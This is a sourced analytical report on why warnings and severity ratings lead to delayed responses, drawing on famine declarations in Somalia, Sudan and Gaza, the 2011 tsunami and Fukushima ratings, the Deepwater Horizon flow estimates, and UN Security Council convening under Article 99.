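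Funding followed a similar course. On the day of the declaration, the UN's $535 million appeal was still more than $250 million short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. declares famine in southern Somalia* (2011). A chart described by ENN, a network of nutrition specialists, shows that funding for Somalia, Kenya and Ethiopia rose somewhat after the first warnings, then drastically after the declaration and heavy press coverage in June and July. DFAT's *The Australian response*, an Australian government evaluation, adds that large relief programmes started even later.

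Checchi and Robinson estimated that the emergency caused 258,000 extra deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. Other assumptions about normal mortality gave totals as low as 143,000. The death rate peaked around June and July 2011, at about the time the UN declared famine.

Rudi Van Aaken of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) told the BBC that about half of the deaths came before the declaration, according to Mmegi's *Somali femine killed 260 000*. UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013) gives about 30,000 extra deaths a month from May to August, which makes about 80,000 between 1 May and the declaration on 20 July, or 31% of the total. For half to have died before the declaration, about 49,000 more must have died between October and April, or about 7,000 a month. That is plausible,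 but surveys covered little of that period and its estimates come mainly from a statistical model. The share who died before the declaration was probably between a third and a half.

### Why the money waited

Donors' counter-terrorism rules are one explanation. Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, controlled much of the famine area, and aid agencies risked prosecution if the group taxed them or took their food. *The Somalia Famine of 2011-2012*, a review from Tufts University, concludes that these legal constraints outweighed humanitarian concerns and that funding stayed extremely limited until the declaration.

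Others emphasise aid access. Al-Shabaab banned food aid in areas it held (Global News, *New report estimates Somali famine killed 260,000 people*), so extra money might not have reached the hungriest people. In *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, Seal and Bailey (2013) mainly blame the war and the tactics of all sides, including governments. Their account explains why a drought became a famine better than it explains why donors acted in July.

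A third explanation is that donors were waiting for the word "famine". Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) argues that governments changed their stance only when public attention made inaction embarrassing.

The timing favours this third account, at least for funding. Al-Shabaab dismissed the declaration as propaganda within days and kept its ban, so access to its territory had not suddenly improved when funding surged. The United States eased its counter-terrorism rules about two weeks after the declaration, which suggests that it could have done so earlier. The rules also can't explain late funding for Ethiopia and Kenya, where al-Shabaab did not control the drought areas. But press coverage grew in the same weeks, including pictures of refugees reaching Kenyan camps, and a single case can't separate the effect of the declaration from the effect of the pictures.

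### Two forecasts of famine that did not come true

In January 2017 FEWS NET warned that Somalia could have another famine that year, and donors responded on a large scale within months. In September 2022 the Famine Review Committee went further and projected famine in Somalia's Baidoa and Burhakaba districts before the end of the year. Neither forecast was followed by a famine classification.

Both warnings were false alarms by the usual definition, but aid may have helped prevent famine. The Feinstein International Center's *Understanding famine trajectories could transform prevention efforts* compares recent crises and classes 2017 as "arrested deterioration" and 2011 as a "cliff-edge" collapse. In 2017, donors and agencies remembered 2011, al-Shabaab held fewer towns, and agencies could send cash by mobile phone. Rain also helped in early 2023.

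Later studies estimated about 45,000 extra deaths in Somalia in 2017 and 2018, and about 43,000 in 2022. Each toll was about a sixth of that in 2011, but these crises show that tens of thousands of people can die without any area passing the famine threshold. During the first crisis, Oxfam's *Drought in Africa* (2017) complained that aid still came quickly only when suffering was massive and visible.

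These cases show that donors will sometimes pay in response to a forecast, even outside the schemes that release aid automatically. They don't show that a forecast works as well as a declaration, because the famine of 2011 was one reason donors took the later warnings seriously. The same part of Somalia was at risk again in 2026. In September the IPC warned that, in a plausible worst case, displaced people around Baidoa would face famine, but by November the risk was receding, according to the IPC's *Somalia* (2026).

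### Sudan's objections

War broke out in Sudan in April 2023. In February 2024 Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that a child was dying every two hours in Zamzam, a large camp for displaced people in Darfur. The Famine Review Committee found famine there, with reasonable evidence, about six months later. Two weeks after that, Sudan's government agreed to reopen a border crossing from Chad that aid agencies badly needed. The finding may have contributed to that decision, though American diplomats were also pressing for the crossing to reopen.

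Sudan's government disputed the finding and in December 2024 withdrew from the IPC, calling its reports unreliable and an affront to the country's sovereignty. The committee published its next findings the following day, reporting famine in more camps and in the Nuba Mountains. Because the committee could proceed without the government, the withdrawal didn't stop a declaration, but it made data harder to collect.

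In November 2025 the IPC announced that it had found famine in El Fasher and Kadugli, based on conditions in September (Michigan Public, *A declaration of famine is rare. It's now happened twice in 2025*, 2025). The finding came too late for El Fasher, which the besieging force had captured about a week before the announcement, after a siege of well over a year.

Declaring a famine also raised less money than it had in 2011. Donors gave less than half of what the UN requested for Sudan in 2025, when the United States and several other governments cut aid heavily. Schoenthaler (2026) reported in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* that in November 2026 FAO and the World Food Programme still counted Sudan among the five places facing the gravest threats.

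### Gaza and the missing death rate

In March 2024 the committee projected that famine was imminent in northern Gaza. De Waal points out in *Famine in Sudan, Famine in Gaza* that some 55% of people in the two northern governorates were already in phase 5, nearly three times the share that the food threshold requires. But the IPC couldn't show that malnutrition and deaths had passed their thresholds.

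FEWS NET then concluded that all three thresholds had possibly, even probably, been passed in April. The World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2024) records that the committee reviewed that analysis and did not find it plausible. The two disagreed largely over how much food was arriving through commercial and private deliveries. Both used the same thresholds, but with such poor data, exact thresholds did little to settle the disagreement. In June the committee reported that more food had reached the north and that the projected famine had not occurred, though the risk remained high.

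Governments have also put pressure on the analysts. In December 2024 FEWS NET warned of famine in North Gaza, and the US ambassador to Israel publicly called the warning irresponsible because it relied on outdated population figures. FEWS NET, which depends on American money, withdrew it within days. A month later the new administration's freeze on foreign aid took the network offline, leaving the IPC without its main independent check for several months. FEWS NET was publishing again by August 2025, but outside the IPC partnership, according to the World Peace Foundation's *How Many People Have Died of Famine in Gaza?*.

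Israel blocked nearly all supplies to Gaza from March to May 2025. On 29 July, an IPC alert said that two of the three famine thresholds had been breached (reported in the NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza*). On 22 August, the IPC's Famine Review Committee found famine in Gaza Governorate with reasonable evidence. Analysts had inferred that the third threshold, the death rate, had been breached.

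Israel rejected the finding. The Jewish Chronicle's *The figures don't add up on the UN-backed Gaza famine report* argued that authorities had recorded only about six deaths a day across the whole territory. It said the famine threshold would require more than 30 times as many, even if all six had been in Gaza City. The comparison is flawed because those six deaths were attributed to malnutrition, while the threshold covers all deaths except those from injury, including hungry people killed by infections. But the critics are right that nobody had measured the death rate directly.

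They also complained that the IPC had lowered the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%. The 15% threshold applies to a different measurement, the circumference of a child's upper arm, and analysts had already used it to classify famine in Sudan and South Sudan.

In December 2025, two months into a ceasefire, the IPC reported that Gaza was no longer in famine. De Zwarte and colleagues describe this as a retraction, but Wageningen University & Research, where de Zwarte works, explains that the classification changed when key indicators fell below the threshold. Conditions improved after more food arrived, which doesn't imply that the August finding was wrong.

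Missing data are a wider problem. According to the World Bank, the latest global report on food crises had no usable figures for 18 of the 65 countries and territories it selected, its lowest coverage in a decade. A government that wants to avoid a famine declaration can keep surveyors out. The reasonable-evidence rule only partly removes that incentive, because the rule still requires solid data on two thresholds.

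### Crowding below the cut-off

Analysts can also slant their judgements when a threshold has consequences. The best evidence is in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz and colleagues, 2025), though it concerns the boundary between phases 2 and 3 rather than famine. An area enters phase 3, which signals an urgent need for aid, when at least 20% of its people are in phase 3 or worse.

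Lentz and colleagues grouped 9,394 area assessments from 2017 to 2023 by that percentage, in five-point steps. They fitted a smooth curve to estimate how many areas would fall at each step if the cut-off had no influence. The 15% step, just below the cut-off, had 46% more areas than the curve predicted, while the 25% step had 15% fewer and the 30% step had 19% fewer. The shortfall above the cut-off roughly matched the surplus below it, as would happen if analysts had moved borderline areas down.

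Across 1,849 assessments, a plain average of the survey measures the analysts had used put 293.1 million people in phase 3 or worse, while the analysts had agreed on 226.9 million. By that average, the IPC missed 66.2 million people, or more than one in five. Only about 6.5% of this undercount came from areas near the cut-off, so most of it reflects general caution.

The plain average is also an imperfect benchmark, since local analysts may have good reasons to discount a measure and may have allowed for food aid already on its way. But the result held when the researchers dropped each measure in turn, and the undercount was largest where the measures disagreed most. Lentz and colleagues suggest that analysts may be afraid of raising false alarms. More than 20 aid officials and analysts had told them in interviews that the usual worry was inflated numbers, so the analysts may have been correcting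 for a bias that doesn't appear in the data.

The researchers found no undercounting at phase 4 and above, where the guidance is clearer, and their sample included only one famine, so their result can't show that analysts hold back famine findings. It does show that people can still hesitate over a numerical threshold when they have to agree on the number.

### Credibility against delay

The famine threshold seems to have brought both credibility and delay, largely through different parts of the system. Published criteria and an independent committee made the finding hard to dismiss in 2011, and they allowed the IPC to report famine in Sudan and Gaza despite objections from the governments concerned. Much of the delay comes from requiring a high death rate. The IPC could keep the committee and the criteria but ask donors to release money earlier, when famine is projected or when the food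 and malnutrition thresholds are met.

Earlier triggers would produce more false alarms, and nobody has measured how many. Researchers could work out when each threshold was first met in every area the committee has reviewed since 2011, using only the data available at the time. They could then count the weeks gained by acting on food and malnutrition alone, and the false alarms, in which deaths stayed below the famine line without a large increase in aid. Malnutrition is high in parts of Somalia even in ordinary years, so there might be many false alarms.

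Testing whether the label itself affects funding requires a different comparison, between areas just above and just below a threshold. There are too few famines for this, but there are thousands of areas to compare at the boundary between phases 2 and 3. Simply comparing the areas on either side would mislead, because analysts partly choose which side an area falls on. Researchers could instead sort the areas by the survey average, which the analysts don't control, and check whether aid jumps where that average crosses 20%.

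## Why is severity first rated too low?

Hunger assessments tend to underestimate severity, and officials facing other disasters have also started with figures that were far too low. A measured threshold can't help until the figure is corrected, because the event appears to fall below it. In the three cases from 2010 and 2011 below, the first rating was too low by a factor of ten or more, and correcting it took between about 40 minutes and almost two months. The causes and remedies differ across the cases.

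### When the instruments saturate

The largest earthquake in Japan's recorded history struck off the north-east coast at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The forecasts below come from the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013).

| Time | New information | Waves forecast for Miyagi | Waves forecast for Iwate and Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49 | Magnitude 7.9, from Japanese seismometers | 6 m | 3 m |
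| 15:14 | A buoy 10 km offshore shows the sea rising fast | Over 10 m | 6 m |
| 15:30 | More readings from buoys and tide gauges | Over 10 m | Over 10 m |
| About 15:40 | Magnitude 8.8, from seismometers worldwide | No change | No change |

The agency's fast method first put the earthquake at magnitude 7.9, but the final magnitude was 9.0. The method measures the strongest shaking among waves that repeat every five seconds or less. A very large earthquake breaks a longer stretch of fault over a longer time, which adds slow waves but hardly strengthens the fast ones, so the reading almost stops rising above about magnitude 8. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times more energy, so the first reading understated the energy by a factor of about 45.

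A slower method should have caught the error within 15 minutes, but the shaking exceeded the range of most of Japan's sensitive seismometers. The agency also had little reason to doubt its first figure, because research had led it to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area.

The agency thinks the low forecasts may have persuaded some people that the sea walls would protect them. Akira Nagai, a senior official there, said the mistake "led to a slow evacuation" (Cyranoski, *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates*). About 20,000 people died or went missing, though nobody can say how many would have left sooner with a better forecast.

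The forecast for the Fukushima coast was still six metres when the first large wave reached the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant at 15:27. The waves there reached 14 to 15 metres, according to the Government of Japan (2011), and flooded the backup generators in the basements. A correct first forecast would have given the plant's staff less than 40 minutes' notice, enough to get people to higher ground but not to move the generators.

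### A warning in words

Since March 2013 the agency has checked whether its first magnitude estimate for a very large earthquake could be too low, while still issuing the first warning within about three minutes. It checks how far the strong shaking extends, how strong the slow waves are and how far the ground has moved. Measuring ground movement would have given a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds in 2011.

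If the checks raise doubts, the agency sets the measured magnitude aside and assumes the largest earthquake it expects in that area. It then describes the expected waves as "huge" or "high" instead of giving a height, and can add that a tsunami like the one in 2011 is coming. About 15 minutes later, once it has better measurements, it replaces the words with numbers. People are tempted to compare a height in metres with their sea wall, even when the forecasters have little confidence in the figure, but they understand "huge" mainly as a warning to leave.

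The agency also now rounds its forecasts up, reporting expected waves of three to five metres as "5 m". In 2011 it announced a first wave of 0.2 metres, which may have convinced some people that the danger was small. While a major warning is in force, it now says only that it is observing a tsunami until the waves exceed a metre. These rules make overestimates more likely, which the agency accepts because a power cut can stop a corrected warning from reaching people.

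In November 2016 a magnitude 7.4 earthquake hit the same area, and coastal residents left well before the much smaller waves arrived, as Lies (2016) reported for Reuters. The evacuation was a good result for evacuation planning, but it didn't test the warning in words, because the fast method can measure an earthquake of that size.

When an earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula on 30 July 2025, the Japan Meteorological Agency first put it at magnitude 8.0 and, 12 minutes after it struck, issued an advisory for waves of up to a metre. About an hour later it raised the magnitude to 8.7 and the forecast to three metres, and local authorities told about two million people to evacuate. The US Geological Survey settled on 8.8, about 16 times the energy of the first estimate. The low rating delayed preparations by an hour but probably caused no deaths in Japan, because the waves had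 well over 1,000 km to travel. The revised forecast proved too high, since the largest wave measured in Japan was under 1.5 metres. One woman died when her car went off a cliff, reportedly as she was evacuating.

### A scale that waits for confirmed releases

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. One official at Japan's nuclear regulator was responsible for Fukushima's provisional rating, and the government's Investigation Committee later reconstructed his reasons.

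| Date in 2011 | Level | Evidence he relied on | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 3 | Emergency cooling systems could not inject water | Fuel in one reactor began to melt that evening |
| 12 March | 4 | Readings implied that over 0.1% of a reactor core's radioactive material had escaped from the fuel | A reactor building exploded, and the government extended the evacuation zone from 10 to 20 km |
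| 18 March | 5 | Two further explosions and a jump in radiation implied that several per cent had escaped | Three reactors had melted down |
| 12 April | 7 | Estimates of the total release into the air | Releases had fallen sharply |

On 14 and 15 March, the plant's owner, TEPCO, told the regulator that tens of per cent of the fuel in three reactors was damaged. The official did not base the rating on this because the test for level 5 was how much radioactive material had escaped from the fuel, which fuel damage doesn't show directly.

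A level 7 rating requires an estimate of how much material has reached the environment. The official asked for a computer analysis on 17 March, but judged the first results too unreliable because many readings from the plant were missing. In early April a separate government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was about to publish its own estimate, which exceeded the level 7 threshold. The official returned to the computer analysis, found that it gave a similar figure and used it, although the analysts told him it still wasn't accurate enough for a rating.

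The estimate of Fukushima's radioactive release didn't need to be very accurate to justify a level 7 rating. *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), from Japan's industry ministry, METI, puts the release at 370,000 terabecquerels, a measure of radioactivity, and the threshold for level 7 at several tens of thousands. If the threshold is 50,000, the estimate could have been seven times too high and the accident would still have qualified. A spokesman for the regulator blamed the month-long delay on a lack of reliable monitoring data, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl*. The lack of data explains part of the delay, but the regulator was also waiting for more precision than the decision required.

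The delay had little effect on the evacuation. In drills, officials based evacuation advice on computer predictions of radiation doses, but in the real accident the government went by the condition of the plant (NERIS, 2012). It ordered the 20 km evacuation while the rating was still 4 and didn't review the zone after the rating rose to 7. Most of the radioactive material escaped in the first few days, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta's *INES Scale Reassessment of the Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi* (2011), so an evacuation that waited for level 7 would have come far too late.

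The low rating probably did more harm to public trust. France's nuclear regulator rated the accident level 6 on 15 March, when Japan's official rating was 4. Any scale that requires confirmed harm, as some scales for AI incidents do, will cause similar delays. The plant's condition was a better basis for action because officials could observe it before the release.

### A company with an interest in a low figure

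The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, and oil began to leak from the well, which BP mostly owned. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, gives the estimates up to June. The last estimate comes from PBS and the U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well*.

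| Date in 2010 | Official estimate (barrels a day) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Up to 1,000 | Apparently a figure from BP, with no supporting documents |
| 28 April | 5,000 | A one-page note by a scientist at the US ocean agency, NOAA |
| 27 May | 12,000–25,000 | Minimum estimates by a new group of government and outside scientists |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | Pooled estimates from six of the scientists |
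| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | Pressure readings at the leak, sonar and better video |
| 2 August | 62,000, falling to 53,000 as the reservoir emptied | Pressure in the closed well and models of the reservoir |

BP had a strong reason to prefer a low estimate of the spill, because federal law set fines of up to $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the company had been grossly negligent. In May 2010 BP said there was no way to estimate the flow accurately. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by withholding information about the flow.

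That doesn't explain the estimate of 5,000, which remained official for a month. The NOAA scientist behind it wanted to warn his superiors that 1,000 was much too low. He judged the oil's speed by eye, chose 15 cm a second from a possible range of 7 to 30, left out one of the two leaks and called the result very rough. The government then published the figure without the method or the caveats.

BP's interest may have mattered more through its control of the data. On 12 May it released 30 seconds of video of the main leak, and within a day three outside scientists had produced much higher estimates. If half of what was escaping was gas, as people then assumed, their figures implied 10,000 to 50,000 barrels of oil a day from that leak alone. Outside experts could probably have corrected the official figure weeks earlier if they had seen the video.

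The government's group of experts then made a different error by publishing only its low estimates. Its range of 12,000 to 25,000 consisted of the lowest figures its video analysts thought possible. Some had also given maximum estimates above 50,000, but the group withheld these because it considered them less reliable.

Higher estimates prompted action. The day after the figure rose to 5,000 barrels a day, President Barack Obama made his first public statement on the spill, and the homeland security secretary declared it a "Spill of National Significance", which allowed the appointment of a national commander. Responders insisted that the low figures never limited their work because they had planned for the worst case, which they estimated on 23 April at 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day. The commission's staff couldn't rule that out. But the White House budget office reportedly refused to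 let NOAA publish its worst-case models, and the staff thought public discussion of such figures might have created more urgency.

The clearest harm the low estimate may have caused was a delay in stopping the leak. In late May BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the well for three days but failed to stop the flow. US prosecutors later said that BP's engineers had already concluded that this was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. The official estimate at the time was 5,000, so the plan looked much more promising to outsiders than it was. A realistic figure might have led BP and the government to prepare sooner for the sealed cap that stopped the oil on 15 July.

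### Counts that lag behind events

An epidemic can look small because officials are counting cases from a few weeks ago. If cases double every 11.7 days, as the genome analysis estimated for Bundibugyo virus in 2026, a count that is 20 days out of date includes only about 31% of the current total, even if officials missed no cases up to that date.

In Congo the gap in mid-May was far larger. Modellers estimated 50 to 100 times as many infections as laboratories had confirmed. Lag therefore explains only a small part of the undercount. Most of the missing infections must have been in patients whom nobody had tested or recognised, so faster reporting alone would not have corrected the count. Once an epidemic starts to shrink, a lagging count also becomes too high if officials mistake old infections for current ones.

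### Bias or noise

These cases are famous because they turned out to be very severe, which makes them a poor guide to how often first ratings are too low. Suppose officials rate 1,000 events, of which 100 are major and 900 minor, and get 10% of each kind wrong. They will underrate 10 major events and overrate 90 minor ones. Anyone who studies only the 100 major events will find 10 ratings that were too low and none that were too high, although overrating was nine times as common.

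In the best-known study of volcanic alert levels, Alexandra Winson and colleagues reported in 2014 that only 19% of the alerts issued before eruptions between 1990 and 2013 accurately reflected the hazard, rising to about 30% for larger eruptions. Alerts were more accurate at volcanoes with blocked vents, probably because these volcanoes give longer and stronger signs of unrest. The figures cover only unrest that ended in an eruption, so they can't show whether volcanologists underrate unrest in general.

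Hurricane forecasts are more useful because the US National Hurricane Center checks them against every storm, including those that fade. In a 2020 study of 30 years of forecasts, Benjamin Trabing and Michael Bell found that the largest errors in predicted wind strength came from storms that strengthened or weakened very quickly. Forecasters tend to overrate storms that weaken quickly and underrate those that strengthen quickly, but only the underrated storms are likely to become notorious disasters.

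Estimates are sometimes revised downward, even in the famous cases. The Japanese regulator raised its estimate of the Fukushima release from 370,000 to 770,000 terabecquerels in June 2011, then cut it to 480,000 in February 2012, according to the Investigation Committee. TEPCO, which had the most obvious interest in a low figure, published the highest estimate, 900,000, in May 2012. For the oil spill, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) reports that a scientific review left the government's total of 4.9 million barrels unchanged, but in 2015 a federal judge put the total at 4 million.

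Still, some of the underrating is real bias. Saturated instruments can only read too low, a lagging count is always too low while an event is growing, and a scale that requires confirmed releases can't rise before they happen. The hunger assessments are also evidence of bias, because the researchers did not choose crises by how bad they became.

Researchers could test other systems by grouping events by their first rating instead of their final one. If first ratings are only noisy and officials have allowed for how rare severe events are, upward and downward revisions should roughly cancel out within each group. If first ratings are biased low, ratings in most groups should rise on average. The Japan Meteorological Agency could do this for every tsunami forecast since 2013 by comparing the first height forecast with the highest wave measured, though its forecasts should now tend to be too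 high because it rounds them up.

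## Does a warning or a right to convene produce a decision? The UN and NATO

Officials can rate a threat correctly, warn the right people in time and still get no response. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, examined this problem in the case of wars. Early signs of a war are usually ambiguous, and taking them seriously forces leaders to make difficult choices, so leaders have a motive to doubt the warning or wait for more evidence. A right to convene might help because it lets one official or government raise the threat with everyone else. The UN and NATO have both had such rights for more than 75 years.

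### The cable from Rwanda

In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, faxed headquarters that an informant had described a hidden weapons store and a plan to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Markings on the fax show that his mission sent it at 6.45 p.m. on 10 January, New York time, according to Unredacted (2014). Dallaire intended to seize the weapons within 36 hours. According to a commentary on the *January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*, headquarters vetoed the raid at once and told him to inform Rwanda's president. The militia hiding the weapons belonged to the president's party. The genocide began 12 weeks later and killed at least half a million people.

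Headquarters had reasons for caution. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a raid in Somalia three months earlier, and the United States and other permanent members of the Security Council were pressing the peacekeeping department daily to avoid a repeat, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Headquarters also knew that it had only one unverified source. The informant was less reliable than he seemed, though nobody in New York knew this at the time. He had called himself a top trainer in the militia, but his widow later told investigators that he was a driver. The National Security Archive, which published her statement, describes him as a much more complicated figure than earlier accounts suggested.

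Doubts about the source were a good reason to hesitate over a raid, but not to do so little else. Headquarters told Dallaire to brief three embassies in Rwanda's capital but didn't tell the whole Security Council, which would have taken almost no effort. A UN inquiry concluded in 1999 that headquarters should have told the Council. Dallaire and his civilian superior asked again in January and February for a more assertive approach, but headquarters remained passive.

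The National (2023) notes that some critics also blame the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, for not using his formal right to bring the danger to the Council. Doing so would probably not have been enough. The Council met on Rwanda on 5 April, two days before the genocide began, and renewed the peacekeeping mission without strengthening it. On 21 April, when the killing was visible worldwide, it cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. In May it changed course and authorised 5,500 troops, but governments were slow to provide them and few arrived before the killing ended in July.

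### Which warnings persuade

*Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) examines how the American, British and German governments, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe received warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. Christoph Meyer said the findings challenge the habit of blaming leaders' lack of political will (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*). Whether a warning persuades its recipients depends on the kind of conflict, the politics of the moment and how they regard its source.

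This adds a third explanation for late action to the two tested earlier on US disasters and disease outbreaks. An official may have the information and be willing to act, but not believe the warning. That fits fairly well with Rwanda, where an unknown man's story reached a department already nervous about raids. The warning also looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Kofi Annan, who ran the department, and his deputy Iqbal Riza later said they received so much information that they had missed the cable's significance. People remember this cable because the killing happened, and nobody has counted the similar cables that were not followed by killing.

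### El Fasher

Disbelief is a much weaker explanation for what happened in El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, besieged the city for 18 months before capturing it on 26 October 2025. They killed more than 6,000 people in three days, according to UN News. The warnings came from many sources the recipients already trusted. Mahjoub, in *These atrocities in Sudan were entirely predictable*, lists aid agencies, Western governments' own staff and a Yale University laboratory that tracked the RSF's preparations and reported continuously to members of the Security Council.

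The Council had even made a decision in June 2024, 16 months before the city fell, when it demanded that the RSF end the siege. It sent nobody to enforce the demand, and outside powers went on arming both sides in the war. Four days after the city fell, the Council condemned the assault (Massoud, *UN Security Council condemns Sudan’s RSF for 'ethnically motivated atrocities'*, 2025). That same day, Tom Fletcher, the UN's aid chief, accused its members of apathy (Sudan Tribune, *‘Blood on our hands’*, 2025).

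Inquiries came more readily than protection had. On 14 November the UN Human Rights Council, a separate body, held a special session and asked its fact-finding mission to investigate urgently (UN Human Rights Council (2026)). The mission reported in February 2026 that the RSF's campaign bore the hallmarks of genocide. It also noted that nobody had heeded the UN's repeated warnings of atrocities (Global Issues' *Sudan* (2026)). By July the UN was issuing similar warnings about El Obeid, another Sudanese city, where it had verified 15 drone strikes in three weeks of June. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, again called on the Security Council to act urgently.

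One press account, *Heroism, horror and the pits of hell*, alleges that American officials blocked an assessment the government needed before it could trigger an intervention to prevent genocide, and that Britain never updated its own assessment during the siege. If that is right, officials avoided triggering an intervention by leaving the required assessments unfinished.

### The Secretary-General's right to call the Security Council

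Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring a threat to the Security Council, whose president must then call a meeting. Sievers and Daws (2026) explain in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99* that counts of its use range from four to more than a hundred, because Secretaries-General have often raised a crisis without citing the article. The table gives the main cases from their list, several of which are debatable. Most surviving records give days rather than hours.

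| Crisis | The Secretary-General's step | Formal Council meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | Speech on 25 June, at a meeting the US had requested | Already meeting | Call for North Korea to withdraw; a call for military help two days later |
| Congo, 1960 | Letter, 13 July | Same day | Peacekeeping force approved overnight |
| Tunisia, 1961 | Appeal during a meeting, 22 July | Already meeting | Call for a ceasefire the same day |
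| East Pakistan, 1971 | Memorandum, 20 July | 4 December, 137 days later | Soviet vetoes blocked a ceasefire demand |
| Cyprus, 1974 | Letter, 16 July | Same day | No resolution until Turkey invaded four days later |
| Lebanon, 1976 | Letter, 30 March | None that year | None |
| US hostages in Iran, 1979 | Letter, 25 November | 27 November | Unanimous call on 4 December to free them; Iran did so in January 1981 |
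| Iran–Iraq war, 1980 | Letter, 23 September | 26 September, after informal talks | Call to stop fighting on 28 September; the war lasted until 1988 |
| Lebanon, 1989 | Letter, 15 August | Same day | Statement urging a ceasefire |
| Gaza, 2023 | Letter, 6 December | 8 December | US veto of a ceasefire resolution |

When a letter led to a formal meeting, the Council met within three days, and on the same day in three of the six cases. Only the Congo letter led directly to a new field operation. The Council adopted demands in several other crises, but the governments concerned often ignored them.

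The short convening lags exclude the time before the Secretary-General wrote. Iran had held the American hostages for three weeks before Kurt Waldheim sent his letter, and the war in Gaza was 60 days old when António Guterres sent his. Walter Dorn's *Early and Late Warning by the UN Secretary-General* finds that most such warnings came late or only supported what member states had already said. In the great majority of conflicts, the Secretary-General gave no warning.

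The obligation to meet may discourage Secretaries-General from invoking Article 99. In 1976 Waldheim wrote about Lebanon's civil war without citing the article, and the New York Times suggested that he wanted to avoid forcing a formal meeting that Arab governments opposed. WHO officials had a similar fear in 2014 about convening their Emergency Committee on Ebola. Sievers and Daws add that a Secretary-General looks ineffectual if he calls a meeting that produces no result, and that acting on one war invites complaints about the wars he left out. Boutros-Ghali, Annan and Ban Ki-moon never formally invoked the article. In 2002 Annan's spokesman said that a phone call had replaced the formal letter.

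Any member of the Security Council can also demand a meeting, so Article 99 matters most when no member wants to raise a crisis, which is a narrower use than its reputation suggests. In 2026, diplomats nevertheless asked all six candidates to succeed Guterres how they might be more active, including by using Article 99.

### Congo in 1960 and Gaza in 2023

The Congo became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Its army mutinied within days, Belgian troops intervened, and the government asked the UN for military help on 12 July. The next day Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General, asked the Security Council to meet at 8.30 that evening. Overnight the Council passed a resolution authorising him to "take the necessary steps" to provide military assistance (quoted in JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter*, 2024). The first troops landed on 15 July, and the force eventually grew to about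 20,000.

The Council met almost as quickly after Guterres's letter on Gaza. He urged it to press for a humanitarian ceasefire, and the United Arab Emirates circulated a draft resolution it had already begun to write. Two days after the letter, 13 of the 15 members voted for the resolution and Britain abstained, but the United States vetoed it.

A two-day difference in the convening lag can't account for such different results. In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union both voted for the force, while the three other permanent members abstained. The host government had asked for help, and Hammarskjöld made a specific request that he could carry out himself. In 2023 the Council already knew the facts and had voted on seven drafts about the war, adopting one. Guterres hoped that publicity would change the American position, but the United States had considered a ceasefire and opposed it,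 and convening the Council could not override its veto.

Agreement over the Congo didn't last either. By September the superpowers supported rival Congolese leaders, and a Soviet veto blocked the Council. The matter then went to the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote and none has a veto.

### When a veto blocks the Council

The UN General Assembly's 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution allows it to meet in an emergency special session when a veto stops the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace. The session can open within 24 hours of a request from a majority of UN members or any nine of the Council's 15 members, and vetoes don't apply to the Council's vote. The Assembly can recommend measures, including the use of armed force, but it can't order states to take them. It opened eleven such sessions between 1956 and 2022.

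The first two began within four days of each other and are useful to compare. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in late October 1956, and Britain and France vetoed action in the Council. The Assembly met on 1 November and called for a ceasefire within hours. On 5 November it set up a peacekeeping force, and Britain and France stopped fighting the following night. Soviet tanks entered Budapest on 4 November to crush the Hungarian uprising. The Assembly met that day and told the Soviet Union to withdraw, but the Soviet army stayed and put down the uprising.

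Both sessions convened and voted quickly. The main difference was that the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain, whose currency was in trouble, while nobody was prepared to put comparable pressure on the Soviet Union. The Assembly's vote may have made it easier for Britain to back down, but the vote alone is unlikely to have made Britain do so.

Later sessions look more like the one on Hungary, and the votes on Ukraine and Gaza did not stop the fighting. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly met within three days, and 141 states demanded that Russia withdraw. Four days after the United States vetoed a resolution on Gaza in December 2023, the Assembly resumed an older emergency session and demanded a ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, in a resolution described in the law journal *JUSTICE*.

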